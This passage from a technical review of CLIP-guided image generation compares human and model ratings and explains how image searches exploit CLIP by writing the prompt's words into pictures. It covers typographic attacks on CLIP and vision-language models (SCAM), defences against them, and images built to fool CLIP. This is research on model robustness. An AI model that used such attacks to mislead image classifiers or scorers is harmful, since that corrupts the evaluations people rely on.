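| Sketch of a 3D printer by Leonardo da Vinci | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
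| Autogyro flying car, "trending on artstation" | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Astronaut in the style of van Gogh | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Baba Yaga's house, fantasy art | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Pickled eggs, tempera on wood | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| "Effervescent hope" | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Tower of Babel by J.M.W. Turner | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Futuristic city in synthwave style | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
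| Mean | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

VQGAN-CLIP has the highest rating on every prompt except the synthwave city. Its average lead over CLIP-guided GLIDE is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.26 across the 12 prompts, so the lead probably does not depend on one or two prompts. CLIP guidance raised GLIDE's rating by about a point, although raters in OpenAI's own evaluation of GLIDE preferred classifier-free guidance.

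Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of raters, but the ratings suggest six per image. Averages of six whole numbers, rounded to one decimal place, can end only in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8. All 48 averages in the table do, which would be very unlikely with most other numbers of raters. Six raters per image is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that more raters would probably not reverse it.

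The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. Crowson and colleagues wrote them from their experience with these models, though without knowing how the systems would do on them. Eleven of the 12 prompts name a medium, a style or an artist, or mention ArtStation, a website for artists. VQGAN-CLIP got its lowest rating on the exception, "effervescent hope". None of the 12 is for a photograph. GLIDE often produced photorealistic pictures even when the prompt named a painter. In a further comparison, the prompt was for Hokusai's rice farming, and GLIDE produced clear images of rice fields that looked nothing like his work. Crowson and colleagues counted this as a failure, but someone who wanted a picture of a rice field might not.

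Raters also had to give a higher score to a poor-quality picture that matched the prompt than to a better-looking one that did not. This rule suits a test of text match. But because of it, the 4.6 rating cannot support the paper's other claim, that VQGAN-CLIP's pictures have higher visual quality than its rivals'.

The selection of images favoured the rivals, because each of their pictures was the best of five, while each VQGAN-CLIP picture came from a single run. The advantage is smaller when computing time is considered, since a V100 graphics card takes about 49 seconds to generate five GLIDE pictures and 188 seconds to generate one VQGAN-CLIP picture. But the rivals also required training a generator on images and text together, which VQGAN-CLIP avoids.

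Crowson and colleagues tested style separately. They generated images from the prompt "a painting by" followed by the name of each of six artists, then ran the images through Google's reverse image search, which finds similar pictures on the web. The most similar image was always a real painting by the named artist. Google's system did not guide the image generation, so this is slight evidence that the style transfers to another scorer. The test did not cover subject matter, since the prompts named none, and an artist's name written in a picture might have helped the reverse image search.

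### Ratings from other groups

Outside raters gave lower scores. In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) paid people with backgrounds in art and design to judge thousands of VQGAN+CLIP pictures, with two annotators for each experiment. One experiment crossed 51 subjects with 31 styles, and the annotators rated how well each picture showed its subject and style, again from 1 to 5. Concrete subjects in figurative styles averaged 3.54, and abstract subjects in abstract styles averaged 3.05.

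Both figures are well below 4.6, and the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Pairing every subject with every style produces prompts an experienced user might avoid, such as a website in the style of ancient Egyptian art. The annotators also used a different rubric and had no rival systems for comparison. But their average may be closer to what a newcomer would get from the program. Liu and Chilton had also planned to test subjects without a style, but dropped the idea because the pilot images were too poor to evaluate.

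In another experiment they tested whether a longer search pleases people more. They saved each picture every 100 steps, up to 1,000, and the annotators chose their favourite from each of 72 such series. If people had no preference, the median choice would be between 500 and 600. It was 400, and the most common choices were 200, 100 and 500. The CLIP loss was lowest at the end of the run, so the later gains on the guiding scorer did not transfer to people's preferences. Liu and Chilton suggest that the longer runs exaggerated contrasts, while the earlier pictures looked softer. (In Lao Beyer and colleagues' search, SigLIP kept rising between 200 and 400 steps, but SigLIP measures text match and these annotators were choosing the picture they liked best.)

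They also found that pictures from different random starts varied noticeably in quality. Crowson and colleagues' study used only one VQGAN-CLIP picture per prompt, so it is somewhat uncertain how a second run would have done. Another recurring problem was lettering in some pictures, including "DADA" in one meant to show happiness in the style of Dadaism.

Galanos, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *AffectGAN*, tested whether the pictures convey an intended emotion. They combined CLIP with a VQGAN that they trained on 81,444 artworks, and searched it by codebook sampling. They made 32 pictures from prompts that paired one of four emotions with one of eight types of painting, such as "A depressed cityscape". Fifty participants said which emotion each picture elicited, choosing one of the four or writing their own answer. Their answers matched the intended emotion 68% of the time for depression,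 65% for anger, 62% for calmness and 36% for happiness, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among the four.

Some of that success may come from faces with the right expression, or stylised emoji, which often appeared in pictures of other things, including landscapes. Like the written word "happy", a smiling emoji lets viewers name the emotion even if the landscape around it doesn't convey it. Galanos and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for pictures without such faces. Participants rated the quality of the pictures at only 3.0 to 3.4 out of 5, depending on the emotion, even though many participants came from the researchers' own networks.

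Ibarrola, Lulham and Grace (2023), in *Affect-Conditioned Image Generation*, specified emotion separately from the prompt. They trained a small network to predict from a CLIP embedding how pleasant and exciting people find something, and how much in control it makes them feel. The search minimised the usual CLIP loss plus a penalty for missing a target on these three scales. This is a demanding test of transfer, because both terms depend on CLIP and one distorted embedding could satisfy both.

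Twenty-seven participants saw pairs of pictures steered toward opposite feelings, half from VQGAN+CLIP and half from CLIPDraw, a program that searches over the curves of a drawing. Participants could clearly tell happy from unhappy pictures and calm from excited ones. They could not pick out the pictures meant to make them feel in control, although several found that question hard to understand. Their ratings of how well the pictures fit the prompts did not change consistently when the search also targeted a feeling.

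### Scores from a preference model

Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 benchmark compares VQGAN+CLIP with later generators. The scores are HPSv2's predictions of what people would choose, not new human ratings. These rows come from the table published with the HPSv2 code, with scores rounded to one decimal place.

| Generator | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
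| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| VQGAN+CLIP | 22.6 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| DALL·E mini | 21.5 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| FuseDream | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| GLIDE | 13.9 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |

VQGAN+CLIP's average HPSv2 score is well above GLIDE's, which fits the human study, and 3.4 points above FuseDream's. The lead over FuseDream deserves little weight, because HPSv2 predicted human preferences hardly better than chance when comparing pictures from those two programs. If it favoured VQGAN+CLIP in most of those pairs, as the averages suggest, people may have liked the two programs about equally.

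The differences between styles are more informative, because a general tendency to overrate VQGAN+CLIP's pictures would raise all four of its scores. It trails Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 1.1 points on concept art and 1.4 on paintings, but by 4.2 on photos. Photos are its worst category and GLIDE's best, and VQGAN+CLIP's lead over GLIDE falls from 10.3 points on concept art to 4.8 on photos. So the 12 artistic prompts of the human study probably favored VQGAN-CLIP. Its raters approved of the match between picture and prompt, including the artistic style. Crowson and colleagues were not aiming for photographic realism, and both the photo scores and the FID of the VQGAN grid suggest that the search did not achieve it.

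## Images that spell out the prompt

Liu and Chilton found "DADA" written in a VQGAN+CLIP picture. Such lettering is a shortcut to a higher CLIP score because web captions often repeat words that are visible in the image.

### Why letters raise the score

CLIP learned by matching each image with its own caption. If the image is a book cover and the caption gives the title, reading the title is enough to match them.

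*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measured how often images in LAION-2B contain words from their captions. The researchers used a program to find and read the text in nearly two billion images, then compared it with the captions. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images. In about a third of all pairs, the image contained at least one word from its caption. On average, 15% of a caption's words also appeared in the image, or 30% when near matches are counted to allow for misreadings.

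The same researchers also tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a CLIP model trained on other data. They erased the text from LAION images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead erased randomly chosen areas of the same kind of shape, it fell only to 0.326, so the text itself contributed about 0.03. The makers of LAION-2B had discarded pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28, so a difference of 0.03 could decide whether a pair was kept.

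The researchers also made images of single words on plain backgrounds. OpenAI's CLIP gave these an average score of 0.317 against the word shown. LAION images without text averaged 0.322 against their own captions, after the filter had removed low-scoring images. An image of just the word in a one-word prompt can therefore score about as well as a photograph scored against its own caption.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found part of the mechanism inside CLIP. They studied single neurons, units that each output a number for a given image, in RN50x4, one of OpenAI's ResNet versions of CLIP. For each neuron, they collected the dataset images that gave the highest output and used gradient search to make new images that maximised it. According to OpenAI, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book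 character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it.

The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note with that word on it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, a search can raise the neuron's output by producing either one, and a few letters may be easier to reach from the current latent than a convincing picture of a spider.

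### Projections that keep or remove spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP's reading can be separated from its recognition of things. They first used the image encoder alone to match ImageNet photographs with pictures of the written category names. The encoder picked the right name out of 1,000 for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance, so it connects written words with what they mean. But CLIP could also read strings of random letters. Given a picture of such a string, it picked the same string out of 20,000 texts 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. Meaning could not have helped with the random strings, which suggests that reading is at least partly a separate ability.

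They then looked for the part of the embedding that holds this ability. Their method multiplies CLIP's image embedding v and text embedding t by a matrix W before comparing them:

s_W(T, I) = (Wt · Wv) / (‖Wt‖ ‖Wv‖).

W turns the 512 numbers of each embedding into a smaller set. A penalty on ‖𝟙 − WWᵀ‖, where 𝟙 is the identity matrix, keeps the rows of W close to length 1 and perpendicular to one another, so W acts as a projection that keeps some directions of the embedding and discards the rest.

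Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its category name, a random word or nonsense string, a plain picture of that string, and a copy of the photograph with the string written on it. Materzyńska and colleagues trained two matrices with contrastive losses like CLIP's own:

- "Learn to spell" brings the labelled photograph close to the string written on it, and separates photographs from their category names.
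- "Forget to spell" brings the labelled photograph close to the original photograph and its category name, and separates it from the string.

The first worked best with 64 dimensions and the second with 256.

To test how the projections affected a search, the researchers used VQGAN+CLIP to generate 1,000 images from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings, then repeated this with each projection. They checked the images with a text-recognition program, and counted an image as containing text if a detected word covered more than 10% of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

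"Learn to spell" produced text 25.43 percentage points more often than plain CLIP and 54.92 points more often than "forget to spell". Plain CLIP therefore produced text 29.49 points more often than "forget to spell", so its rate was at least 29.49%. It was probably not much higher, since Materzyńska and colleagues appear to put the "forget to spell" rate close to zero.

Ordinary searches may not spell out the prompt at the same rate of roughly 30%, because half of the prompts were nonsense strings like "vfnpcd", which give the search nothing to draw except the letters. Plain CLIP produced text more readily for these strings than for real words. The real words were also unusual prompts because they were single words and often abstract, such as "economics" or "equal". A longer description of a scene gives the search more to depict and more letters to write, so it may lead to less text. However,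 the 10% rule misses small or scattered lettering, which could make the measured rate too low.

The near-zero rate for "forget to spell" also leaves out text-like texture in its images for nonsense strings. This texture looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet, so the letter-matching rule would not count it. Text detection also doesn't measure image quality. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained "forget to spell" without the penalty on W, every search ended in the same red pattern, which contains no text but doesn't show the prompt either. With the penalty, the samples showed the prompts' visual concepts, though no outside raters judged them.

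A further test used 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels. Plain CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and CLIP with the "forget to spell" projection did so in 77.2%. The improvement carried over to real photographs although the projection had trained only on computer-rendered text. However, the projection lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 56.7% to 50.4% on ImageNet.

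Later methods lose less accuracy on clean images. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced CLIP's reading to a small number of attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, in the second half of the network. Blocking what these heads add to the image's summary vector raised accuracy on mislabelled ImageNet photographs by up to 22 points and lowered it on clean ones by less than one. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found such heads without labelled data. Its method raised the average accuracy of five OpenCLIP models on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 45.6% to 82.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point.

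Both papers test classification. Hufe and colleagues say they could not test attacks designed to get around their defence, because writing a word on an image is not differentiable. A search through a VQGAN is differentiable, so it would exploit any reading ability left in the other heads. Guiding such a search with one of these altered CLIP models would therefore be a harder test of the defence than a handwritten label.

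### Whether the shortcut transfers

Another CLIP model is a poor check, because it has probably also learned to recognize written words. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 gave the plain pictures of words an average score of 0.368, higher than the 0.317 from OpenAI's model. The parrot-captions researchers also trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION images in which their program had detected no text, and it gave the same pictures an average of only 0.163. Different models use somewhat different scales, but this gap is large. Used as a held-out scorer, the text-free model should give low scores to many images that only spell out the prompt. It is weaker in general, though, with 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet against 63.3% for OpenAI's model.

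*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of models. It used 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so chance is 50%. One control set covered the writing, and another replaced it with printed text. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each model chose the object.

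| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (LAION-2B) | 99.2 | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

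OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which the LAION aesthetic predictor uses, chose the written word more often than the object. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, the starting point for PickScore and HPSv2, also did badly, though training on human choices may have changed how those two scorers respond to text in images.

SigLIP, the held-out scorer in Lao Beyer and colleagues' experiments, did much better, but handwriting still lowered its score by 12 to 18 points. Its training data explain part of the advantage. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same data, the SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and the CLIP models 69.0%.

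Data filtering strongly affects how often handwriting misleads a model. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, chose the object 88.7% of the time despite the handwriting. A version trained on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly did so 71.2% of the time. Filtering with CLIP therefore seems to pass its reliance on text to the next model, so a held-out scorer may share this weakness even if it has a different name and different weights.

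These tests probably understate the problem for image search. The SCAM photographs show a real object alongside the word, but an image produced by search may contain the word "peas" and nothing else recognisable. A model that usually ignores a sticky note on a clock might still rank "peas" first for such an image in an R-precision test, because nothing in the picture supports another answer.

General vision-language models, which take an image and a question, vary widely in how much text in an image misleads them. The smaller LLaVA models, which use a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as their image encoder, were easily misled. The encoder explains at least some of this weakness, but not all of it. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a less susceptible encoder, it did no better on their photographs. However, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic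 Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, improved the answers of several general models by switching off the encoder attention heads that read text.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most reliable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. A model from either company would probably be better than a second CLIP at judging images that spell out the prompt, especially since it can be asked what the image depicts. Westerhoff and colleagues tried warning the models by adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but the models remained about as vulnerable.

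Text-recognition software will detect most large lettering in an image, but not whether the lettering belongs there. Materzyńska and colleagues show images generated for prompts including "stop sign" and "snickers", and a good picture of either should contain writing. A person would accept the letters on the sign but object to a bowl-shaped blur labelled "peas". An automatic check therefore needs to test both whether the prompt calls for text and whether the object is still recognisable once the text is covered.

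### Penalising text

One remedy leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a second, negative prompt to the search. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) tried this with drawings. It uses curves, typically 256, instead of an image generator. The curves start out random, and the method uses gradients to adjust their positions, thickness and colours until CLIP matches the drawing to the prompt. Frans and colleagues hoped that using strokes instead of pixels would favour simple shapes that people recognise.

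Letters are also simple shapes made of strokes, and they often appeared in the drawings. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and the one for "Third Eye" has both words scattered across it. CLIPDraw averages the score over randomly cropped and tilted copies of the drawing, as VQGAN-CLIP does with its images. Without these copies, the drawings scored well but looked like nonsense to people. The copies evidently help against adversarial textures but do not keep writing out of the drawings.

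For the prompt "Hashtag", CLIPDraw wrote the word many times. Frans and colleagues ran the search again from the same starting curves with a penalty for matching "Words and text". With n for the embedding of this negative prompt, the search maximised

cos(v, t) − 0.3 × cos(v, n).

The new drawing had fewer words and instead showed faces like those on social media. Frans and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect. They report that negative prompts often made no noticeable difference, and that they could not find one that reliably improved drawings in general.

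The penalty's weight of 0.3 may be one reason. Letters that raise the match with the prompt by 0.03 improve the total unless they also raise the match with "Words and text" by 0.1 or more. A specific word may well add more to the prompt match than the penalty subtracts. A heavier penalty would suppress more writing, but it would also remove the letters from a stop sign and could pull the picture away from the prompt.

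Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui, trains an extra token to go before the category name in the prompt, so that the text embedding matches the object and not the writing in the image. When Hufe and colleagues tested it on OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, accuracy on the Materzyńska photographs rose from 50.6% to 82.8%, compared with 60.6% for their own method. Hufe's method did better on two other sets of mislabelled photographs. Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image encoder, so a search guided by the new text embedding could still find letters that raise the score.

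## CLIP guidance against classifier-free guidance in GLIDE

OpenAI's *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. CLIP guidance uses the gradient of a CLIP score, and classifier-free guidance uses no scorer. CLIP guidance did better on the CLIP score, but people preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance. In Crowson and colleagues' later human study, however, the version of GLIDE that used CLIP got higher ratings than the version that did not.

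### A push at every step

GLIDE's evaluations used 250 denoising steps. At each step the diffusion model receives the current noisy picture x and the prompt T, and predicts the noise in x. From this prediction the program computes a mean μ and a variance Σ, then draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian distribution. CLIP guidance shifts the mean:

μ̂ = μ + γ × Σ × ∇(v(x) · t).

Here v(x) is CLIP's embedding of the noisy picture, t is its embedding of the prompt, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values of x. If both embeddings have length 1, v(x) · t is the CLIP score. The scale γ sets the strength of the guidance, and γ = 0 means no guidance.

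The factor Σ appears because the method makes high-scoring pictures more likely without replacing the diffusion model's own distribution. Suppose the probability of each possible next picture is multiplied by exp(γ × score), and the score is roughly linear over such a small step, with slope G for a pixel value y. The distribution of y becomes proportional to

exp(−(y − μ)² / 2Σ) × exp(γGy).

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with mean μ + γΣG and the same variance, Σ. CLIP therefore shifts the mean more at steps where Σ is larger.

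CLIP guidance differs from the BigGAN and VQGAN searches, which score the finished picture and use that score to revise one latent. It adjusts each noisy picture once and never uses the finished picture's score to revise the starting noise. The diffusion model also keeps denoising the picture after each adjustment, and may remove some of what CLIP's gradient added. That probably makes adversarial textures harder to build up than in a search of raw pixels, but 250 small adjustments can still add up.

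### A CLIP that can read noise

For much of the process x is mostly noise, but OpenAI trained its public CLIP models on clean pictures. *GradCheck* (2024) shows how much this mismatch can matter for a small image classifier. A classifier trained on clean pictures correctly labeled 99.2% of clean pictures but only 26.65% of noisy ones from a diffusion model. A copy trained on noisy pictures reached 64.1% on the noisy ones, even though the noisiest third had no visible structure.

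Nichol and colleagues trained new CLIP models on noisy 64 × 64 pixel pictures and compared one of them with a popular program by Crowson that guides a diffusion model with a public CLIP. Crowson's program needs distorted copies of the picture and extra loss terms to produce recognisable pictures. The noise-trained CLIP needed neither, and Nichol and colleagues judged its pictures as good or better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training CLIP on noisy pictures, because the two CLIP models guided different diffusion models and a separate model, GLIDE's upsampler, enlarged one set of pictures.

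Training on noise should also make the gradient harder to exploit. A change of a few faint pixels can alter the output of a model trained on clean pictures, but noise drowns such changes out, so a noise-trained model has to rely on larger shapes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, put a number on this. If a loss is bounded by C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ can change by at most

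C × √(2/π) / σ

for each unit of distance that the image moves. They also ran 1,000 gradient steps on random backgrounds, with no diffusion model involved. A noise-trained classifier produced shapes resembling the target birds, and an ordinary one did not. The limit becomes looser as σ shrinks, which suggests that the protection is weakest in the last steps, when the picture is almost clean. (*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) adds adversarial attacks to the noisy training pictures.)

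### Guidance without a scorer

Classifier-free guidance gets its direction from the diffusion model itself. During a second round of training, Nichol and colleagues replaced 20% of the captions with an empty text, so that GLIDE learned to make pictures both with and without a prompt. At each step the program asks for both predictions of the noise and extrapolates from one through the other:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + γ × (ε(x, T) − ε(x, ∅)).

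ε(x, T) is the predicted noise given the prompt, and ε(x, ∅) is the prediction given the empty text. With γ = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With γ = 3 it is 3ε(x, T) − 2ε(x, ∅), which exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The scales of the two methods are not comparable, since "no extra guidance" is 1 here and 0 for CLIP guidance.

The formula is related to classifiers through Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a text given a picture is proportional to p(x | T) / p(x). If both noise predictions were exact, their difference would point along the gradient of that ratio's logarithm. In practice the predictions are not exact, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) notes that the difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

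Classifier-free guidance was developed partly out of a suspicion about its predecessor, classifier guidance, which pushes the picture along the gradient of an image classifier. This resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, so it might improve FID and the inception score, which both depend on a classifier, more than it improves the pictures. Classifier-free guidance gave a similar trade-off between those two measures without any classifier gradient. CLIP guidance follows CLIP's gradient, so it might likewise improve the CLIP score more than it improves the pictures.

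### What CLIP measured and what people chose

GLIDE's main model has 3.5 billion parameters and makes 64 × 64 pixel images, which a 1.5-billion-parameter upsampler enlarges to 256 × 256. Nichol and colleagues first tested both kinds of guidance on COCO captions at a range of scales and scored the 64 × 64 images. For the same worsening in FID, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. In the trade-off between FID and inception score, classifier-free guidance was nearly always at least as good.

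They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, and tested this with human raters. Each rater saw two of the enlarged pictures and chose either the more photorealistic one or the one that better matched the caption. If neither was clearly better, each method got half a win. A first round of comparisons found the best scale for each method, 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. (The best FID came at a classifier-free scale of 1.5, so FID was not a good guide to what raters found realistic.) The final round had 1,000 comparisons for each question and gave these Elo scores:

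| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

In the Elo system, a method whose score is D points higher than another's wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). (GLIDE's appendix prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would give the losing method the higher score.) The scores therefore correspond to these win rates, with ties counted as half a win:

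| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance beats no guidance | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance beats CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| Classifier-free guidance beats no guidance | 73% | 78% |

CLIP guidance had little or no effect on realism. OpenAI's later study of DALL-E 2 used the same protocol and had 95% intervals of about three points either way, so the 52% for realism may well be chance. The 69% for caption match is far outside that range. People did find that CLIP guidance made the pictures fit their captions better, but the improvement was smaller than the CLIP score implied. It was worth about three-fifths of the Elo points that classifier-free guidance gained.

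### A different CLIP with the same preference

One CLIP model guided the pictures and another computed these scores. The guide was the large noise-trained model, a ViT-L that divides a 64 × 64 picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The evaluator was OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, which is smaller and was trained on clean pictures. Although the evaluator played no part in the guidance, it still gave higher scores to the method that people rated lower, even for caption match.

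Half of the guide's initial training data came from the dataset used to train OpenAI's public CLIP models, and both models learned by contrastive training. They could easily share errors, such as scoring certain colours or textures too highly, which would make the held-out score overstate the improvement.

The results fit the adversarial-example hypothesis but do not prove it. CLIP guidance may have added objects and colours that the caption called for but arranged them badly. That would raise the CLIP score but might not improve human ratings, even though the picture would not be strictly adversarial. Raters may also have found it easier to recognise the caption in a more realistic picture. In addition, the CLIP scores came from small pictures at many guidance scales, while people judged enlarged pictures at one scale per method. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same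 pictures with a model unrelated to CLIP and checking whether small shifts or blurring removed the gain in CLIP score.

### The study with the opposite result

In Crowson and colleagues' study, CLIP-guided GLIDE scored higher than classifier-free GLIDE on 10 of the 12 prompts and level on the other two. The average difference is 0.93 points with a standard error of about 0.24 across prompts, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one or two prompts. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

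| | Nichol and colleagues | Crowson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main diffusion model | 3.5 billion parameters | 300 million, trained on filtered data |
| Guiding CLIP | Noise-trained ViT-L | Noise-trained ViT-B, trained on filtered data |
| Prompts | Captions of COCO photographs | 12 prompts, mostly artistic |
| Pictures shown | Unselected | Best of five |
| Question | Realism and caption match, asked separately | Match from 1 to 5, ranked above quality |
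| Higher result | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance |

The released GLIDE has 783 million parameters including the upsampler, or 941 million including its CLIP as well. Its size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Nichol and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on their full data, and classifier-free guidance worked well on it. The Elo scores imply that the small model's guided images beat its unguided ones on caption match 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the large model. However, the researchers did not test CLIP guidance on the small model with human raters.

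The filtered data seem more important. OpenAI removed pictures of people, and some violent images and hate symbols, before training the model it released. Classifier-free guidance can only exaggerate what the diffusion model already associates with a prompt. If the model has learned little about Leonardo's sketches, adding the prompt will hardly change its predictions in the right way. A CLIP model can supply some of the missing knowledge. The released CLIP was trained on a wider range of pictures, which combined the diffusion model's data with a filtered version of the original CLIP dataset. When Nichol and colleagues paired the filtered diffusion model with a public CLIP trained on unfiltered data, the two could produce some recognisable facial expressions.

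The results for individual prompts fit this explanation only partly. CLIP guidance gained 1.7 points on the Leonardo and Turner prompts and 2.2 on the synthwave city, where style matters a lot. But it gained only 0.5 on the van Gogh astronaut and 0.1 on the Aivazovsky city. COCO captions mostly describe everyday scenes, so Nichol and colleagues' result is little evidence of how well either method handles painters' styles.

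Showing the best of five may also have helped CLIP guidance. Nichol and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance produced the best pictures most reliably, and choosing the best of five removes some of that advantage. Nichol and colleagues also used raters to tune the guidance scales before their comparison, while Crowson and colleagues don't describe any tuning.

The instructions don't fully explain the conflict. Ranking match above quality would remove classifier-free guidance's lead in realism, but that method also won when OpenAI asked separately about caption match. What counts as a match also changed, since a photorealistic picture suits a COCO caption but not a request for an oil painting.

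OpenAI's study is better evidence about ordinary scenes and a well-trained generator, because it made far more comparisons and used unselected pictures. The other study gives some reason to think that CLIP guidance helps when CLIP has learned a style that the generator has not. Testing both methods on both models with both sets of prompts would resolve most of the uncertainty.

*UPainting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a system from Baidu, weakly supports the point about style. It added the two kinds of guidance together, using three public CLIP models that had not been retrained on noisy images. It gave them a blend of the noisy picture and the diffusion model's estimate of the finished one, and left CLIP out of the first 10 of 50 steps. Two raters preferred the results to Stable Diffusion's, especially on complex scenes, whose prompts often named styles and lighting. UPainting also had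 its own diffusion model and training data, so these ratings don't isolate the effect of CLIP.

### After GLIDE

OpenAI's next system, DALL-E 2, still used CLIP but not its gradient. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes one model that predicts a CLIP image embedding from a caption and another that turns the embedding into a picture, with classifier-free guidance. Raters found the pictures about as realistic as GLIDE's (a 48.9% win rate) and slightly preferred GLIDE's for caption match, but found DALL-E 2's more diverse in 70.5% of comparisons. CLIP classified the apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod with 99.98% confidence, but when the second model turned the image's embedding back into pictures, they showed apples and never iPods. The embedding evidently contained information about the apple that CLIP's comparison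 with the text did not reflect.

Classifier-free guidance has since become the standard method, but it can inflate scores too. *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised its scale on Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20. CLIPScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all rose, although the sample pictures became oversaturated and developed artifacts. The paper also compared newer guidance methods with classifier-free guidance at a matching strength. One of them, Z-Sampling, beat classifier-free guidance at its usual strength on HPSv2 for 90% of prompts from Pick-a-Pic, but beat it at the matching strength for only 74%. The paper's own method, built to exploit this bias, fell from 62% to 48%. So a method that uses no scorer can still get inflated scores if its typical flaws happen to raise them.

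A noise-trained CLIP can also help set the strength of classifier-free guidance instead of supplying a gradient. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues, 2025) tried several scales at each step and kept the one that scored best with CLIP and other small evaluators. Every candidate is a mixture of the diffusion model's own two predictions, so no CLIP gradient alters the pixels. On Google's Imagen 3, raters preferred the results to the default ones in 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons on two general sets of prompts.

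## Images evolved to match many captions at once

Earlier searches tried to make a picture of something and produced adversarial textures as an unwanted by-product. In *CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) set out to fool CLIP. They looked for a single image that CLIP would score higher on each of many captions than real pictures of what the caption described. The name echoes earlier work on synthetic fingerprints that match many real ones. They published a revised version as *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2024).

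### Ten titles and one image

The main test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. CLIP had probably seen these works in training and was unlikely to confuse them with one another. With T₁ to T₁₀ for the ten titles, the search maximised the worst of ten scores:

min over k of s(T_k, g(z)).

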